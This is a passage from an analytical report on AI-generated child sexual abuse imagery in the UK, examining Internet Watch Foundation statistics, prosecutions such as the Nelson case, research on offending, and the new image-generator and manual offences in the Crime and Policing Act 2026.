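For the first report, analysts studied one month of posts on a single forum devoted to child abuse images. According to the IWF's *'Worst nightmares' come true*, they assessed 11,108 AI images and found that 2,978 broke UK law, while nearly three quarters were not confirmed as illegal. Of the 2,978, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs, and 564 of those were in category A. The study showed what some offenders could already make, but it did not measure how common the material was elsewhere.

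When Nelson was convicted in August 2024, the IWF called the case "a landmark moment which should sound the alarm". On the day he was sentenced, it published *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures* (2024), which mostly relayed a Sky News report and again called the case a landmark. The page accurately described his software as a "3D character generator", but a reader who saw only the headline could have assumed that he used the kind of image generator covered by the 2023 report.

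Nelson seems to be the only defendant who featured prominently in the IWF's campaign. Its later statements relied more on its own data and on what analysts saw offenders discussing. The IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), published in March, reported that offenders were discussing using hidden cameras to film real children and turning the footage into AI videos. Dogan's conviction later that year, for altering photographs he had secretly taken in public, makes that warning more credible.

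### What the IWF's figures count

The IWF counted reports in its annual figures for 2023 and 2024, but images in its main figures for 2025 and 2026. A report is a tip-off or a find that an analyst has assessed, and it may contain one image or thousands. The IWF (2026) said in the summary of its 2025 annual report that it now separates its data on reports, web addresses, images, videos and children.

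| Period | Reports with AI abuse material | Images and videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | |
| 2024 | 245 | |
| January to October 2024 | 199 | 6,459 images and videos |
| January to October 2025 | 426 | 5,560 images and videos |
| 2025 | | 8,029 realistic images and videos |
| 2025 | | 4,512 images |
| January to June 2026 | | 6,310 images |

In the ten-month figures from the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the trend depends on the unit counted. Reports more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of images and videos fell by 14%. The same work by the same analysts could therefore support a campaigner's claim of rapid growth or a sceptic's claim of decline.

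Videos complicate the comparison further because each counts as one item, however long it lasts. A total that adds videos to still images can therefore fall even if the amount of material grows. The IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* reports that it found 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

The totals can also change quickly. The 2025 total of 8,029 is about 2,500 higher than the figure for January to October. Unless the IWF reclassified earlier material, it found nearly a third of the year's items in November and December.

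*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), a news report on the IWF's October 2026 announcement, gives the most recent figures. The IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The IWF (2026) confirms on its own page that the half-year count exceeded the 2025 total. However, its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 realistic images for 2025, which would make the increase 38%. The IWF may have revised its data or used slightly different definitions.

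The choice of 2025 as the baseline matters more. Only 13 of the AI items found in 2024 were videos, so the IWF must have found at least 6,446 still images in the first ten months of that year. The total for the first half of 2026 was a record compared with 2025, but slightly below the total for those ten months of 2024. The monthly rate was still about 60% higher than in 2024, so the number did grow, but less steadily than readers of the headline might think.

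None of these figures measures the number of offenders, because one person can make thousands of images and many people can share the same one. The total also depends on where analysts search and what the public reports. Nelson sent images to customers in private chats, which a hotline may never see. The police found the images by seizing his devices.

Other organisations' figures measure different things. Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of images that children believed had been faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That figure comes closer to counting victims, but relies on what the children believed and includes images edited without AI.

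IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) describes research by the Childlight institute, which found that AI-linked reports to a US hotline had risen from 4,700 to over 400,000. Childlight warned that limited data obscure the true scale. These reports cannot be compared with the IWF's image counts or treated as a count of offenders.

### Lifelike images and real children

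Nelson's case does not support the claim that AI images are lifelike. His pictures looked like cartoons, which is why prosecutors had to rely on the law on derived images. The 2023 forum study is better evidence, since 86% of the illegal images in it were realistic. Essex Police also described Evans's images as highly realistic.

The Nelson case also shows a limit in the IWF's method. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that analysts treat an AI image that looks real like any other abuse image, and a cartoon-like one as a prohibited image. The rule is sensible for a hotline, which usually sees only the picture and cannot trace it to a photograph, as police sometimes could with Nelson's cartoon-like images. Some pictures the IWF records as prohibited may therefore belong, in law, to the more serious class. The effect on its totals is probably small, since it counted only 82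 non-photographic AI items in 2025.

The evidence that real children are harmed is much stronger, since both Nelson and Dogan worked from photographs of real children. Their cases are less informative about pictures that show no identifiable child. For those, the IWF points to survivors of earlier abuse, who it said can be "victimised all over again with just a few clicks" using AI, in its statement on the government's plans for testing AI tools. This applies where offenders use pictures of a known victim, but it does not show that every generated image harms a particular child. The law does not require prosecutors to prove such harm.

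### Viewing images and contact abuse

It is harder to test whether viewing AI images leads people to abuse children in person. Nelson encouraged rape through messages, and nobody could establish whether anyone had acted on them. Evans was convicted of attempted offences against children years before his conviction for AI images, so his record does not show that images lead to abuse either.

The most useful research predates AI-made images. In 2011 the psychologists Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin pooled studies of men who had committed online sexual offences, mostly involving abuse images, in a peer-reviewed analysis. In 21 samples covering 4,464 men, about 12% had an official record of a contact sexual offence. In six samples covering 523 men, about 55% admitted to one when asked. The difference suggests that official records miss many offences, although the men who answered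 may not have been typical.

The same researchers pooled nine studies that followed 2,630 men for one and a half to six years. About 2% committed a new contact offence that became known to the authorities, and 3.4% committed a new image offence. The researchers concluded that there may be a distinct group of online-only offenders who pose a relatively low risk of contact offending.

The Finnish organisation Protect Children surveyed people who were searching for abuse material on the dark web, and the results suggest a greater danger. A peer-reviewed paper in 2022 analysed more than 1,500 responses. Among respondents, 42% said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing such material. They were anonymous and chose to take part, so the percentage may not hold for viewers in general. The survey also does not show that the viewing caused the contact, since people already interested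 in abusing children may be more likely to do both.

Together, the studies give police good reason to check whether someone caught with abuse images has access to children. They do not show that AI images turn viewers into abusers, and none of them separates AI images from other material. The IWF's case for new law does not depend on showing this, because the harm to children whose photographs offenders use is well established.

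### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The IWF accepted that the images themselves were already illegal. Its *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety*, written before the Crime and Policing Bill was published, welcomed two further planned offences, one covering AI models designed to make abuse images and the other covering manuals on how to make such images. Both became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

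Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. A generator is any program, electronic information or service made or adapted for use in creating abuse images. Ordinary image software does not fall under the section merely because an offender misuses it.

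Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence as covering tools for making indecent photographs or prohibited images. The Scottish offence leaves out prohibited images, which fits Scotland's narrower law on possessing them.

Companies as well as individuals can commit the offence, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes. Directors and managers are also liable if they consent to or connive in it. An internet company that unknowingly stores a generator for a user does not commit the offence if it promptly removes the generator, or blocks access to it, once it knows.

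Section 75 widens the 2015 offence of possessing a "paedophile manual". The offence will cover advice on making pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, as well as advice on abusing children directly. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland with a maximum sentence of three years.

The Act also allows ministers to authorise organisations to possess image-generators for purposes such as safety testing. Without authorisation, an organisation that checked whether a model could produce abuse images might break the law. The power does not require any developer to carry out testing.

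It is unclear whether section 72 is in force yet. Under section 255, the Secretary of State sets the start dates for most of the Act by regulations. The first regulations brought only certain provisions into force on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Tang (2026) had overstated this in May, writing in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* that the Act would take effect on that date.

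On 25 August the government's legislation website still marked sections 72 to 76 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Its contents page for the Act, updated to 6 November, listed one start date still to be added to the text, for section 242. This doesn't establish whether section 72 came into force in the autumn. Nobody can be convicted under section 72 for conduct before it comes into force, and no charge under it appears to have been reported.

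In October 2026 the Home Office published police guidance on a similar-sounding offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). That offence concerns "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images, and comes under different sections of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, so the guidance does not show that section 72 is in force.

### What the Act would have changed in these cases

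Section 72 would probably have made little difference to Nelson's case, because he used a general modelling program not designed for making abuse images. Prosecutors might argue that the digital characters he built from children's photographs were image-generators, because he reused them to make further pictures and the Act covers electronic information. No court has considered that argument, and prosecutors would hardly have needed it because they could already charge him with making and distributing the images.

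Section 77 fits Nelson's conduct better. It creates an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, of running or moderating an internet service with intent to facilitate child sexual exploitation. Nelson ran the chatroom where he met the undercover officer. His most serious offences would still have been the counts of encouraging rape.

Prosecutors could have added a charge under section 72 against Castell or Evans if somebody had made or adapted his software for abuse images, but not if it was a general tool. The published accounts do not show which kind of software either man used.

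Under the new law, Cornelius might have faced a manual charge that also covered the instructions he kept for creating AI images, though a court would have to decide whether they counted as "advice or guidance". The 2015 offence already covered his two manuals on child abuse. The main charge against Darlington would still have been blackmail, and prosecutors would still have needed to prosecute Dogan for the images he made.

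The new offence matters most for people who make or sell these tools without making any images themselves. Someone caught with realistic images he has created already faces up to ten years in prison under the 1978 Act, twice the maximum under section 72.

### Objections to the new offences

One objection is that the law should not punish pictures, or tools for making them, when no child was involved. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It struck down a ban on realistic computer-made images because the images recorded no crime and making them created no victim. The government had argued that such images might encourage abuse, but the court called that link "contingent and indirect".

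The ruling does not bind British courts, and Parliament had already taken a different view of pseudo-photographs in 1994. Its reasoning also does little to undermine the cases against Nelson and Dogan. The American court left alone a separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, because those affect the interests of real children. The objection is stronger for cartoon-like images of imaginary children. In England and Wales, a person could face up to five years in prison for possessing a tool made to create such pictures, but only three for possessing the pictures. Parliament could reasonably answer that a tool can produce any number of images, some more serious.

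The defences raise a different civil-liberties concern, because a person who did not know what a tool was for must prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect it. British courts have sometimes interpreted such wording to mean that the defendant only has to raise the issue and the prosecution must then disprove it. It is unclear whether they would do so here.

Section 72 also lacks the general "legitimate reason" defence that the Scottish manual offence has. Its defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. An independent researcher might have to rely on the crime-prevention defence or seek official permission. The restriction is understandable, because a broader defence would give offenders an excuse that is easy to claim and hard to disprove. But it makes independent safety research depend heavily on how ministers use the testing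 power.

### The call for duties on developers

The IWF welcomed the testing power, saying it "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. By March 2026 it was asking the government to go further and require companies to assess and safeguard their models before releasing them. It cited a poll in which 82% of UK adults wanted regulation to ensure AI systems are safe by design. The poll shows that the aim is popular, but not which tests people would support or what trade-offs they would accept. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* called for an AI Bill to make safety by design compulsory.

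This demand addresses a gap in section 72. A developer who releases a general-purpose model without adequate safeguards does not commit the offence just because others use it to make abuse images. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced new Ofcom codes on 16 November. The codes require pornography sites to search for known abuse images, among other measures, but do not create a general duty to test models before release. The IWF said its evidence had helped to shape the codes.

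The prosecutions give limited support for a duty on developers. Evans's use of an AI app and the text-to-image software on Castell's devices suggest that safeguards in such products could help. But Nelson misused a modelling program that has many lawful uses, and testing image generators would not have stopped him.

In October 2026 the IWF used its new half-year figures to urge the European Union to act, alongside renewed calls for stronger safeguards and regulation of AI. Binding EU rules could apply to developers whose models are available in many countries, including companies that never intended their products to be used to make abuse images.
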